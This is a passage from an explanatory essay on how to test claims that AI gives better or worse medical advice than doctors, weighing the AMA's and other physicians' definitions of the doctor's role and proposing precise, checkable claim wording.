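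That trial tested AI as an aid to clinicians, so it doesn't refute Emanuel and his co-authors, who predict that AI will do better alone. But it does show why success at the separate steps is not enough to support their conclusion. Researchers would have to compare the health of patients under AI care with that of patients under a doctor's care.

### Definitions that no AI could meet

The opposite mistake is to define medical advice so broadly that AI fails whatever the evidence shows. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, came close to this in his reply to the *JAMA* essay. According to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), he said that simply performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine, which he called "an art". Nobody can test whether an AI has that art without a way to recognise it in a consultation.

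The AMA takes a more careful position in *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), which defines doctors by lasting responsibilities. Axios summarises these as human connection, clinical judgement and stewardship of technology. The aim, as quoted by Advisory Board, is "not to preserve every task physicians perform today". This definition lets the AMA accept that AI may take over particular tasks, but it also means that no result on a particular task could count against the AMA's view of the doctor's role.

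The best case for a broad definition comes from an ordinary consultation. In *The Most Important Thing AI Can't Do in Medicine*, Chida (2026) describes a patient she saw as a medical student. The woman had abdominal pain and constipation, and Chida correctly suspected irritable bowel syndrome. Chida's supervisor, who had known the woman for a long time, asked the same questions but noticed that she was looking at the floor. He asked what was worrying her. Her sister had just been diagnosed with advanced colon cancer, and the woman feared she had it too.

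Chida and her supervisor reached the same diagnosis, so they would have scored equally on a test of diagnosis. But only the supervisor talked to the woman about her fear and her future cancer screening. The sister's illness was also medically important, because having a close relative with colon cancer can change when a person should be screened.

This is a good reason to include hidden worries in a comparison, but not to assume that AI can't find them. Researchers could give actors a fear to reveal only if asked about it, then count how often AI and doctors discover it. A chatbot would not see the woman's lowered eyes in a text chat, and a new one would not have the supervisor's long relationship with her. But some patients may tell a chatbot things they have not told the clinic. Two people had to leave the Boston study during their chats with AMIE because they really wanted to discuss something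 other than the reason for their visit in their clinic record.

Responsibility is harder to test. Physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis. But according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they argue that weighing a patient's circumstances, accepting risk and taking responsibility for the outcome must stay with people, however accurate AI becomes.

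Weighing a patient's circumstances is a skill, so researchers can compare AI with doctors at it. Laws and institutions decide who is responsible for the outcome. A society may have good reasons to reserve that responsibility for people, but those reasons don't show that doctors give better advice. Responsibility could still improve advice if doctors who must answer for mistakes take more care or check on patients later, and that effect should show up in patients' results.

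Robert Wachter, a physician who has debated the *JAMA* authors, takes a position between the two sides. He expects AI to learn to make sense of messy real cases, but in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), he says the authors neglect what doctors contribute beyond diagnosis and choosing treatment. He accepts that people can reasonably disagree about how much of medicine those contributions make up. The disagreement would be easier to resolve if each side named the contributions it had in mind and said what result would change its view.

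### Wording a precise claim

A claim that AI gives better or worse medical advice than doctors can be checked if it fits this form:

> For [these people or cases], [this AI system], used by [this person], did [this much] better than [this comparator, with these resources] at [this task], as measured by [this result].

The g-AMIE result on diagnosis would read: "g-AMIE listed the correct diagnosis first in 81.7% of 60 text consultations with actors, compared with 53.3% for early-career family doctors who were not allowed to give advice during the interview." The Oxford result would read: "For ten invented illnesses, British adults who used one of three chatbots from 2024 chose the right level of care no more often than adults who used their normal sources."

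A person with chest pain would need a different claim: "Among adults at home with new chest pain, those who asked this chatbot got emergency treatment in time more often than those who phoned their doctor, without making more unnecessary hospital visits."
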